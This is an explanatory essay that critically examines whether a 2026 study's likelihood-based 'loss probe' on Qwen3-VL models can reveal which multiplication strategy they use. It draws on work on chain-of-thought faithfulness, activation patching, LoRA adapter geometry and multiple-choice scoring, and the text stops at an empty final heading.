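# Can a language model's reasoning strategy be read from the likelihood of text describing it?

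## Likelihood, strategy and three meanings of preference

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can also score text it did not write. Some researchers use these scores to study how a model solves a problem. They give it a multiplication problem, attach a sentence describing one way to multiply, then swap in a sentence describing another way, and compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, did this with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text, and inferred from the scores which method the models favour. Whether that inference holds depends on what the scores measure and on what "favour" means.

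### From token probabilities to a loss

The last thing a model computes before a prediction is a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary after the context "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it would pick "that"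 about one time in twelve.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. It can be calculated without having the model generate the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to join the context and the chosen continuation, run the model once over the result, and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually appears. One run is enough because the model outputs a prediction at every position. This procedure, called forced completion, requires access to the token probabilities, which Biderman and colleagues point out many commercial interfaces do not provide.

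Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers usually take logarithms and average them. For a continuation of *n* tokens x₁ … xₙ in a context *c*, the length-normalised loss is

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a lower loss means a more likely text. (Balter and colleagues print the formula with only the context after the bar, but a model of this kind always conditions on the earlier tokens of the continuation too.)

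Take the context "What is 47 × 36?" and the continuation "Split one factor first", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given all earlier text | Negative log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| one | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| factor | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| first | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.001. Their negative logarithms add up to 6.91, and dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. More than half of the total comes from the first token. Once the experimenter has supplied "Split", the remaining tokens are relatively likely. But a model that decodes greedily and gives "Let" a probability of 0.30 at that first position will never write "Split" there.

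A raw loss is hard to interpret alone, so researchers usually compare it with the loss of a neutral opening in the same context. Suppose the tokens of "Let me solve this" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60. Their product is 0.072 and the loss is 0.66 nats, so the loss difference for "Split one factor first" is +1.07. Multiplying this difference by four, the number of tokens, and exponentiating shows that the neutral opening is 72 times as likely. This conversion works only for texts with the same number of tokens, as Balter and colleagues acknowledge.

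Losses are averaged over tokens because every extra token can only lower a product of probabilities, which tilts raw scores towards short texts. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains this problem. But the average loss alone doesn't show how often the model would write a sentence. An eight-token description with the same average loss as the four-token one, 1.73, has a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

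The loss probe infers which strategy a model prefers by comparing its losses on competing descriptions. One description always ranks first, even when all of them are improbable. In an example from *JET* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate answers, dividing likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, although 92% of the probability lies outside both candidates. Each score also covers only one wording of an idea, and the idea's probability is split among all its wordings.

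### Three ways to multiply

A strategy is a procedure for solving a problem, and multiplication has several. One is column multiplication, the long multiplication taught in primary school, which goes digit by digit from the right. For 47 × 36, the first step is 6 × 7 = 42, which gives a 2 to write down and a 4 to carry. Then 6 × 4 = 24, plus the carried 4, makes 28, so the first row is 282. The 3 in 36 stands for 30, so its row is 141 moved one place to the left, or 1,410. The two rows add up to 1,692.

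Distributive decomposition rewrites one factor as a sum and multiplies each part separately, so 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36 = 1,440 + 252 = 1,692. Rounding with compensation replaces a factor with a nearby round number and then corrects the result. It is especially neat for a product like 49 × 51 = (50 − 1)(50 + 1) = 50² − 1 = 2,499, but it also works for 47 × 36 = 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 = 1,800 − 108 = 1,692. The method that takes the least work depends on the digits. Balter and colleagues suggest rounding for factors near a round number, decomposition for something like 47 × 60, and column multiplication when neither shortcut is suitable.

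All three strategies give 1,692, so a correct answer doesn't show which one was used. The strategies are also less distinct than their names suggest. The rows in column multiplication are 47 × 6 and 47 × 30, and a person who decomposes 36 instead of 47 gets the same partial products. The two methods then differ only in whether each partial product is computed digit by digit with carries or in one step. Rounding also uses the distributive law, with subtraction instead of addition. Anyone who sorts solutions by strategy has to decide what counts as a separate strategy.

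A strategy description is a short text that names or outlines a strategy without carrying it out. For example, Balter and colleagues used "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts". This description contains no digits or arithmetic, and it fits 82 × 19 as well as 47 × 36.

### What "the model prefers decomposition" can mean

Someone who says that a model prefers decomposition for 47 × 36 may mean that a description of decomposition has a lower loss than descriptions of the other strategies. This claim is about a handful of fixed sentences, and forced completion is enough to determine whether it is true.

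They may instead mean that the model writes out a decomposition when it is free to write any solution. Checking this requires collecting many freely generated solutions and sorting them by written strategy, the procedure visible in the text. The relevant probability is then the sum over all texts that show a decomposition, most of which need not contain the sentence that the loss probe scored. For example, "40 × 36 = 1,440 and 7 × 36 = 252" shows a decomposition without naming it. In the worked example, the description had a probability of 0.001 as an opening, so 99.9% of free solutions would start some other way. The probability of the description and the frequency of the strategy may well be correlated, since the same model produces both, but that has to be measured.

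Or the claim may be that the model computes the product by decomposition. The model would then have to represent something like 1,440 and 252 in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs, and combine them. This internal computation happens whether or not any text describes it, and it need not match any method taught in school. It can also span many tokens. After a model has written "40 × 36 = 1,440", it can use the 1,440 from that text in later steps, in which case the written strategy is part of the computation.

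The same model could prefer a different strategy in each of these three senses. Suppose its training data included thousands of web pages for teachers with headings about decomposition. After "What is 47 × 36?", the description of decomposition therefore has the lowest loss, at 1.7 nats, against 2.3 for columns and 2.6 for rounding. Later training on worked solutions favoured columns, and 93 out of 100 free solutions set out column multiplication, with 282 and 1,410 in the right places. But before the model writes anything, its activations already contain the numbers used in rounding, 1,800 and 108, and the difference between them, and the final answer comes from there. Without the teachers' pages, the order of the losses might have been different, with no change in the solutions or the arithmetic.

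The three kinds of preference might agree in a real model, but we could not tell whether they do from a low loss on the decomposition sentence.

### Checks on written reasoning and on activations

The columns in the imagined model are a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, formalises this as two steps. The model generates the reasoning from the problem, then generates the answer from both the problem and the reasoning. Because the model still has the problem in the second step, its answer need not depend on the reasoning.

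Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning or an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail, because every explanation simplifies and none would meet a strict standard. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as Sun notes, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies.

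One proxy compares the written steps with a correct chain, and another changes a step and records whether the answer changes accordingly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) treats these as two definitions of faithfulness, the first based on consistency and the second on intervention. The imagined model would pass the consistency test because its columns are correct. It would fail the intervention test because it would still answer 1,692 if a researcher replaced 282 with 292, whereas a model that really adds its rows should answer 1,702. Text that the model samples itself in a given context is on-policy. The edited row is off-policy because it came from elsewhere, and so is an experimenter's strategy description in a forced completion.

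For the activations, a common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some quantity from them, such as the 108 in the imagined model. If the classifier succeeds on new problems, the information is there. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this leaves open whether the model uses it. (The loss probe shares little with the linear probe beyond the name. It trains no classifier and works from output probabilities alone.)

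Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, replaces selected activations with the saved ones, and records how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", looking for replacements that move the second output from "Rome" towards "Paris".

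The saved run could be 78 × 45, which the imagined model would round and compute as 80 × 45 − 2 × 45. Copying only the activations that hold the correction into the run on 47 × 36 should replace 108 with 90 and change the answer to 1,800 − 90 = 1,710. Neither problem has that answer, and swapping digits between them doesn't produce it either, so it would be hard to explain unless the model rounds and compensates.

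Heimersheim and Nanda describe two limits on what such results show. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the activations were sufficient for it, and one that breaks a behaviour shows that they were necessary, but neither finding implies the other. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses anything both runs share, such as the parts that detect a multiplication.

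## The multiplication probe on Qwen3-VL

The study by Balter and colleagues, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, is mostly about accuracy. They gave several models multiplication problems as text, images and, where possible, audio. The models read the numbers almost perfectly but often multiplied them wrongly, and accuracy fell as what they call arithmetic load rose. This is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy dropped to 50% at a load of about 51 for the smaller of the two Qwen3-VL models, which has 30 billion parameters (30B), and at about 74 for the larger, which has 235 billion (235B).

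They then asked whether models favour particular ways of multiplying, which might help explain the errors. They tested this mainly with the loss probe. As further checks, they scored correct and incorrect steps of a calculation and trained the models to write solutions in a single strategy.

### Labelling each problem with its cheapest strategy

Balter and colleagues built a set of 1,000 problems that take different amounts of work under the three strategies. They started from a hand-picked pool and sampled more in three roughly equal groups. Problems meant for rounding have factors within 10 of a round base such as 50, 100 or 250. Problems meant for decomposition have factors that end in zero, are multiples of 25 or split neatly into tens. The column group contains problems with long numbers and many carries, along with ordinary pairs that offer no shortcut.

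Each problem's label is the strategy that takes the least work under a model of the work each strategy requires. For column multiplication, the work is one digit product for every pair of digits, plus a small penalty for carrying. For decomposition, it is only the products that involve non-zero digits of the factor being split, plus the additions at the end, with special low values for trailing zeros and multiples of 25. For rounding, it depends on how far the factors are from the nearest round base.

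For 47 × 60, column multiplication is counted as 2 × 2 = 4 digit products. Decomposition is counted as two, 6 × 7 and 6 × 4, because 60 has one non-zero digit. The difference is two multiplications by zero, which most people would also skip when working in columns. For 47 × 36, both methods need four digit products, so their totals differ only by the small extra amounts added to each count. Balter and colleagues kept a problem only if one strategy had a lower total than every other by a fixed margin, which should have removed near ties like this one.

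These labels identify, for each problem, the method that would save the most work for someone calculating digit by digit. The amount of work each method takes may be quite different for a language model, which may have memorised many two-digit products, for example.

The public release of the data, *MultimodalMathBenchmarks* on Hugging Face, splits the set into 701 training, 155 validation and 144 test problems. The loss probe's main results come from the test problems. The 30B model answered 49.3% of them correctly as text and 46.5% as images, while the 235B model answered 57.6% and 53.5% correctly. The test problems have an average load of 177.4, far beyond the point where accuracy had halved on the main benchmark, so the test set presumably mixes easy problems with extremely hard ones.

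### The likelihood-ratio argument

The description for the column method begins "Column method: start with the ones digits", the one for rounding begins "Round and adjust: use a nearby round base, then compensate", and the one for decomposition begins "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts". Balter and colleagues wrote several paraphrases of each. None contains the numbers being multiplied, so no description can score well just by containing the right digits.

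Their neutral opening was "Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step". They justify comparing each description with it as a likelihood ratio. If the description x_h of strategy *h* and the neutral opening x₀ both have *T* tokens, then in the context *c* of a given problem

−T × (loss difference for *h*) = log [p(x_h | c) / p(x₀ | c)]

The neutral opening is the same for every strategy, so Balter and colleagues conclude that the description with the lowest loss is the maximum-likelihood choice among the candidates, assuming equal priors.

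The argument requires texts of equal length, but the probe's texts differ somewhat in length, so the result is a score for naturalness and not an exact decision rule. The difference in length can matter a lot when the losses are close. In the 30B model with text, the average loss is 7.02 nats per token for decomposition and 7.09 for columns. At those rates, a ten-token description of decomposition would have a total loss of 70.2 nats, and a nine-token description of columns would have 63.8. The description of columns would then be about 600 times as likely as a whole, despite its higher loss per token.

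The assumption of equal priors is harder to interpret. In an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, the data are fixed and rival hypotheses compete to explain them. In the loss probe the model is fixed and rival texts compete. Getting from a text to a strategy takes another step. If the model opens with a description only when it goes on to use that strategy, then

p(x_h | c) = p(h | c) × p(x_h | h, c)

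Here p(h | c) is how often the model uses strategy h on this problem, and p(x_h | h, c) is how often it opens with the exact words x_h when it uses that strategy. The probe measures only the product of the two. To rank strategies by this product, we would have to assume that the model is equally likely to announce each strategy in the experimenter's wording when it uses it.

Suppose a model uses columns in 60% of its solutions and decomposition in 20%. It uses the scored words to state its strategy in 1 of every 1,000 column solutions and 1 of every 100 decomposition solutions. The column description therefore has a probability of 0.0006 and the decomposition description 0.002. The loss probe would pick decomposition, whose description is more than three times as likely, although the model uses columns three times as often.

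### Decomposition ranks first, usually behind the neutral opening

The losses below are averages over the 144 test problems, in nats per token. The last three columns give each description's loss minus the neutral opening's, so a negative number means the description was more likely per token.

| Model and format | Loss of neutral opening | Decomposition | Rounding | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
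| 30B, text | 7.53 | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 30B, image | 4.50 | +0.92 | +1.65 | +0.98 |
| 235B, text | 4.91 | +1.47 | +1.88 | +2.34 |
| 235B, image | 4.19 | +1.46 | +2.21 | +2.27 |

Decomposition has the lowest loss in every row, across two model sizes and two formats. This consistency is the best evidence in the study for some kind of preference. The lead is clear in the 235B model but only about 0.06 nats in the 30B model, much less than the typical spread between paraphrases of a single description.

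In three of the four rows, though, every description is less likely than the neutral opening. If the texts were ten tokens long, a difference of +1.47 would make the neutral opening about 2.5 million times as likely as the description of decomposition. This is unsurprising, since a model has little reason to begin a solution by naming a method in someone else's words. For the 235B model, the ranking therefore compares three openings it would almost never write.

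The numbers for the 30B model with text are negative because the neutral opening is so unlikely in that condition. Its loss of 7.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,900 per token, which is surprisingly low for a stock phrase. The loss falls to 4.50 when the same problems come as images. Perhaps the text prompts made another opening more likely, such as a bare number. The negative numbers therefore don't show that the smaller model is more likely to announce a strategy. The description of decomposition is less likely in the 30B model, where its loss is 7.02, than in the 235B model, where it is 6.38.

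Balter and colleagues also converted the losses into shares by exponentiating the negative loss of each description and of the neutral opening, then dividing each result by the total. An even split among the four texts would give each 25%. On text problems labeled decomposition, the decomposition description received 27.9% in the 30B model and 15.2% in the 235B model. The rounding description received 26.5% and 12.4% on rounding problems, and the columns description received 25.8% and 5.9% on columns problems. Including the neutral opening was sensible because it can take most of the total when no description fits. Its share, calculated from the average losses, is about 68% in the 235B model with text.

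The shares are based on the loss per token, which flattens the differences between whole texts. If they were based on the total loss of ten-token texts, decomposition's share would be close to half, given the 30B model's average losses. The shares also depend less on the problems than one might hope. The 30B model's average losses over all 144 problems imply a share of roughly 27% for rounding, about the same as the 26.5% it received on the problems chosen to suit it.

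### Trap problems shift the scores

Balter and colleagues wrote 30 more problems to exploit known weaknesses of particular strategies. On the problems targeting rounding, the rounding description's share rose from 26.5% to 34.5% in the 30B model and from 12.4% to 15.6% in the 235B model. On those targeting the column strategy, the column description's share rose from 25.8% to 31.7% in the 30B model and from 5.9% to 12.1% in the 235B model. On those that invite a solver to leave out a term, the decomposition description's share fell from 27.9% to 24.1% in the 30B model but rose from 15.2% to 19.3% in the 235B model.

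The scores therefore depend on the numbers in the problem, even though the descriptions contain none. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model gives one description a higher likelihood than the others whatever the problem is. But it does not show that the model rounds. Factors such as 98 and 103 may make the words "round" and "nearby" easier to predict because such numbers and words tend to occur together in training data, and a model that multiplies in some other way could have learned the same association.

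The raw losses are also less striking than the shares. Averaged over all the traps, rounding replaced decomposition as the description with the lowest loss in the 30B model because the losses for the other two descriptions rose more. Rounding's own loss rose slightly, from 7.08 to 7.14, while the loss for columns rose from 7.09 to 7.30.

A more informative test would be whether the 30B model makes more rounding mistakes on the traps aimed at rounding, or writes out more solutions that round. The first would be fairly easy to check, since the dataset on Hugging Face lists an expected type of error for each trap. Balter and colleagues instead report the change in the scores, which comes from only 30 problems divided among several kinds of trap.

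### Correct steps under every strategy

Balter and colleagues recognised that a description's low loss might be due to its phrasing, so they scored steps of a calculation instead. They paired each correct step with a plausible but incorrect one in the same form. For 47 × 36, a pair could be "40 × 36 = 1,440" and "40 × 36 = 1,480". The steps for each problem came from the strategy it was labelled with.

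With text, both models gave the correct step a lower loss on all 144 problems. With images, the 235B model did so on all 144 and the 30B model on 97.9%. The 30B model's misses were all on rounding steps, where it gave the correct step a lower loss 93.9% of the time.

This shows that the models can distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect, and that their losses depend on the numbers as well as the style. It can't show which strategy they use, because they pass under all three strategies. A person who always multiplies in columns can still see that 40 × 36 isn't 1,480. A model that recognises a correct step may also be unable to produce a whole chain of them, and the same two models got roughly half of these problems wrong.

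Since nearly every comparison came out in favour of the correct step, Balter and colleagues looked at the size of the gap between the two losses instead. These are the average gaps in nats per token:

| Model and format | Decomposition steps | Rounding steps | Column steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, text | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 30B, image | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 235B, text | 1.98 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
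| 235B, image | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

Ranking the strategies by largest gap would put columns first in three of the four rows, whereas the loss probe ranks decomposition first in all four. The gap is also a poor measure of preference, because it depends on how implausible the wrong number looks and how much of the step that number takes up. An error that adds 2 nats of loss on one token raises the average by 0.2 in a ten-token step and by 0.4 in a five-token step.

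### What adapters add to the model

Balter and colleagues next tried to push the models towards one strategy at a time. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, from the company whose training service they used, writes the new weight matrix as

W′ = W + BA

where *W* is the original matrix. If *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small. With *n* = 4,096 and the service's default rank of 32, *W* has about 16.8 million entries and the two small matrices together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The trained pair of matrices is called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model.

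For each model, they trained one adapter per strategy on about 1,000 solutions that a program generated from a template. A decomposition solution for 99 × 40 splits 99 into 90 + 9, computes 3,600 and 360, and adds them. A rounding solution for 399 × 399 starts from 400 × 400 = 160,000, subtracts 400 twice, and adds 1. The column solutions go through each digit product and carry.

**Accuracy.** For each model, testing three adapters on 144 problems gives 432 comparisons with the unmodified version. In the 30B model, the adapters changed 113 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. In the 235B model, they changed 117 from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the text accuracies above were calculated from the same original answers, the adapters made about half of the correct answers wrong.

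Balter and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model handles arithmetic better with its own internal preferences than with any single strategy imposed on it. But their control undermines this explanation. Another adapter, trained on text with the general format of a worked solution but no strategy-specific arithmetic, also made answers worse far more often than better. They acknowledge that specialising in one strategy therefore doesn't fully explain the damage. At least with their settings, training on this kind of synthetic text harms the model whether or not the text teaches a strategy.

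The templates may also have caused some of the damage. The decomposition template splits a factor into tens and ones and computes two partial products, which isn't enough for many longer numbers. Balter and colleagues found missing partial products in 12 of the 30B model's wrong answers and 8 of the 235B model's, but no dropped carries or errors of magnitude. The missing products would fit a model that had learned to stop too early, but they account for only a small part of the loss.

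**Directions of the updates.** Balter and colleagues also compared the corrections by writing the entries of each *BA* as one long vector and computing the cosine between pairs of vectors. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For adapters trained on different strategies, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 in the 30B model and from 0.03 to 0.06 in the 235B model. The researchers suggest that the model uses distinct sets of parameters to implement the strategies.

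But adapters can be almost orthogonal even if they learn the same thing. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Suppose two adapters with different random starts receive the same gradient *G*, which determines how training changes the weights. As long as *A* stays near its starting values, *B* grows in proportion to GAᵀ, so the update is proportional to GAᵀA. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps roughly the part of the gradient that lies in a random *r*-dimensional subspace of the inputs. Two small random subspaces of a large space barely overlap, so the expected cosine between the two updates is about *r* divided by the number of inputs, or 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs. Thinking Machines likewise describes LoRA as a random projection of the parameter space.

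For rank 32 and 4,096 inputs, the same formula gives about 0.008. The cosines between the strategy adapters are several times larger, so by this rough estimate the adapters are more similar than their random initializations would make them.

Nearly orthogonal adapters can also change behaviour similarly. Pulici and colleagues trained 150 adapters, each on a different Wikipedia article, and the average cosine between them was 0.0066. When the model answered questions with the relevant article in the prompt, a randomly chosen adapter trained on a different article gave 82% as much improvement as the article's own adapter, apparently because the model had learned to extract answers from a supplied text whichever article it was trained on.

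Balter and colleagues have a better argument than the low cosines alone. They retrained the adapters from different random seeds and found that adapters for the same strategy resembled each other more than adapters for different strategies did. The average cosine was 0.26 within a strategy and 0.11 between strategies in the 30B model, and 0.15 and 0.04 in the 235B model. The difference between the training sets therefore affected the weights beyond the variation between seeds.

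That trace could appear even if the original model had no separate strategies. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, found the same pattern in CLIP models, which link images with text. Updates from separate training runs on the same model and task had an average cosine of 0.42, compared with 0.014 for different tasks, such as recognising cars and handwritten digits. Training on different material is enough to produce different updates, and the three sets of multiplication solutions differ in wording and numbers as well as strategy.

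Kawamoto and colleagues point out that two weight updates can be orthogonal and still affect the same predictions. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a method that forces adapters to be strictly orthogonal when they are combined, but orthogonality alone did not keep their meanings separate.

There is a more basic problem with using adapters to study the base model. The matrix *BA* contains what training added, while the computation that produced the original answers depends on *W*, which is the same for all three adapters. A model that had never multiplied in columns could learn to write column solutions from 1,000 examples, and so could one that had always done so. The angle between the column adapter and the rounding adapter would not tell us which of them we had started with.

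### The "internal router"

In their abstract, Balter and colleagues conclude from the adapters that the base model "maintains a well-tuned internal router", meaning a mechanism that chooses a multiplication strategy to suit the problem. Both models also contain routers of another kind, because they are mixture-of-experts models (*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Such models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small trained router sends each token to a few of them. Their evidence for the strategy-choosing mechanism doesn't come from these expert routers.

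Such a mechanism would require at least two internal procedures for multiplying and a way to select one based on the factors. It would be well tuned only if the selection improved accuracy. The drop in accuracy with the adapters could support only the claim that selection improves accuracy, and the style-only control gives another explanation for the drop. A model with a single fixed procedure, or with a mix of procedures that matches none of the three strategies, could also get worse after training on templated solutions.

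The paper's limitations section more carefully describes the forced-completion technique as a measure of compatibility with certain continuations "rather than a direct readout of the model's internal algorithm". That description is accurate, but the claim about a router goes well beyond it. Supporting that claim would take evidence from activations, such as studies of arithmetic circuits collect.

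### No comparison with free answers

Balter and colleagues let the models generate answers of up to 2,048 tokens with deterministic decoding, and graded them as right or wrong. They could also have checked the written strategy much more simply, by sorting these solutions by strategy and comparing each with the description that had the lowest loss on the same problem, but they report no such comparison.

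The evaluation compared the lowest-loss description with the cost model's label, which can't replace Qwen3-VL's own solutions. If the two agreed, the score might reflect an association between certain numbers and certain words. If they disagreed, the probe might still be right about Qwen3-VL, because nothing guarantees that it uses the lowest-cost strategy.

The adapters offered another way to validate the probe. After training on column solutions, a model should write columns much more often, which its free answers could confirm. If the loss probe works, the column description should then usually have the lowest loss. Balter and colleagues report that the lowest-loss description changed in 313 of the 432 comparisons for the 30B model and in 291 for the 235B model. These totals don't show how many changes were towards the strategy the adapter had just learned.

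## How wording affects the score: lessons from multiple-choice tests

Checks like those missing from the Qwen3-VL study are common in research on multiple-choice testing of language models. Researchers often score each answer option by its probability, much as the loss probe scores each description, and they can check the top-ranked option against an answer key. Their experiments give some idea of how much a ranking depends on the wording of the options.

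### One meaning, many strings

When asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing, "Canada" gets the higher probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain the effect in its title. Strings that express the same idea share a limited amount of probability, so each string can be unlikely even when the idea is likely.

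The probability of the idea is the sum over its strings, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, write it. For a strategy *h* and a problem *c*,

p(h | c) = Σ p(s | c), summed over all texts *s* that express *h*

Suppose a model has one stock phrase for rounding, with a probability of 0.04, and ten phrases for decomposition, with a probability of 0.01 each. Comparing the rounding phrase with any single decomposition phrase puts rounding ahead by four to one. But the ten decomposition phrases add up to 0.10, so the model produces one of them two and a half times as often as it produces the rounding phrase. If one phrase begins with another, only the shorter one counts toward the total, because its probability already includes that of the longer one.

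Balter and colleagues scored several paraphrases of each description, which helps, but they averaged the losses instead of adding the probabilities, and the two methods can rank strategies differently. Suppose two paraphrases of decomposition have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001, two paraphrases of rounding have 0.005 each, and all four are the same length. Adding the probabilities favors decomposition, 0.0401 to 0.01. Averaging the losses favors rounding, because it is equivalent to comparing the geometric means of the probabilities, which are 0.002 for decomposition and 0.005 for rounding.

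### Correcting for a phrase's own frequency

Nobody can list every string that expresses an idea, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only the listed options. They call it domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). For an option *y* after a question *x*,

score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x_domain)

Here x_domain is a short text that sets up the same kind of answer without the question. One example is "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability, but "it was 3 AM" scores higher after the correction subtracts each option's log-probability following "because" alone. The corrected score measures how much the question raises an option's probability, so a rare phrase is no longer penalised for being rare.

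The largest GPT-3 model scored 61.0% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, with raw probabilities and 66.7% with the correction. Scoring by average log-probability per token, as the loss probe does, gave 57.4%. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that Holtzman and colleagues tested, the correction was best or tied for best on at least 62.5% of the datasets. It did badly on some others, including HellaSwag, where the model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage. On that test, the largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with the average per token.

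The PMI correction would subtract a different number for each description, namely its own log-probability in a general multiplication context with no particular factors. Balter and colleagues instead subtracted the loss of a neutral opening. On any given problem, that loss is the same for every description, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

Even so, the correction would be a poor way to find the strategy a model favours overall. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it creates a new kind of competition between questions, because an option that suits many questions has a high baseline and so receives a lower score on each of them. Suppose a model decomposes every multiplication and always describes this in the same words. That description would be about as likely after "What is 47 × 36?" as in a general multiplication context, so its corrected score would be near zero. The correction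 would have removed the kind of preference that Balter and colleagues were looking for.

There is still no standard scoring rule. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), a typical example, uses PMI for CommonsenseQA and two other tests, divides by the number of characters for HellaSwag and four more, and leaves the scores for a grammar test uncorrected. The choice can matter a lot. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the model's chosen option only about 60% of the time. The researchers had chosen PMI in advance, so they could not pick whichever rule gave the best result. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two reasonable setups, which differed in normalisation and several other choices, and got rankings that were largely the reverse of each other. They recommend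 using several prompts for each task, which was consistently useful across their experiments.

### When competition can change the winner

Surface form competition can't always change which option wins. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that idea would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. Wiegreffe and colleagues generalise this into a test: the top option can't change if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

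The strategy descriptions fall far short of passing this test. If each description has 12 tokens, which is a guess, the average loss for decomposition in the 235B model with text corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³³. Nearly all the probability lies outside the three descriptions, and the differences between them are tiny. The ranking may still be right, but the scores can't rule out that competition between wordings has changed it.

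Listing the answer options in the prompt can make a model put more probability on them, but this doesn't always improve accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models and found that when the prompt listed the options with letters and included one worked example, nearly all the probability went to the options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the rank correlation across prompts between this probability and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which Google had trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for GPT-3 curie, which had been trained only to predict the next token. The PMI correction also generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models in the study.

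Listing the three strategies and asking Qwen3-VL to choose one would probably remove most of the competition between wordings. But the choice might still not match how the model multiplies, and the list itself might influence the answer.

### Probabilities that disagree with the written answer

For the loss probe, comparing the top-ranked option with the answer the model gives when it writes freely is a more relevant check than comparing it with an answer key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *My Answer is C* for six models trained to follow instructions. They took the option letter with the highest probability at the first position of the reply, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify its answer.

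On MMLU, first-token probabilities and written answers disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% for the largest and 9.0% for Mixtral. The smallest Llama model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first-token probabilities. On survey questions about public issues, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%, partly because it often refused to answer. A reply may also begin with a word such as "Sure", and the first-token method then ranks A, B, C and D at a position where the model was not going to write any of them.

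Telling models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't eliminate it. Including a sample answer in the prompt could make the mismatch worse. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama model gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added typos, swapped words and reordered the options. For the models with high mismatch rates, the written answers changed less than the first-token choices. For Mistral 7B, whose mismatch rate was only 10.2%, the two were about equally stable.

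These models are fairly old, and larger ones were more consistent, so the percentages probably don't carry over to Qwen3-VL. The loss probe also scores whole sentences instead of one letter, but it has the same weakness because it ranks a few continuations at a point where the model would usually write something else. Wang and colleagues suspected that scores for complete candidate answers might be unreliable too, and called for comparing them directly with written output.

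### Measuring a probability and asking a question

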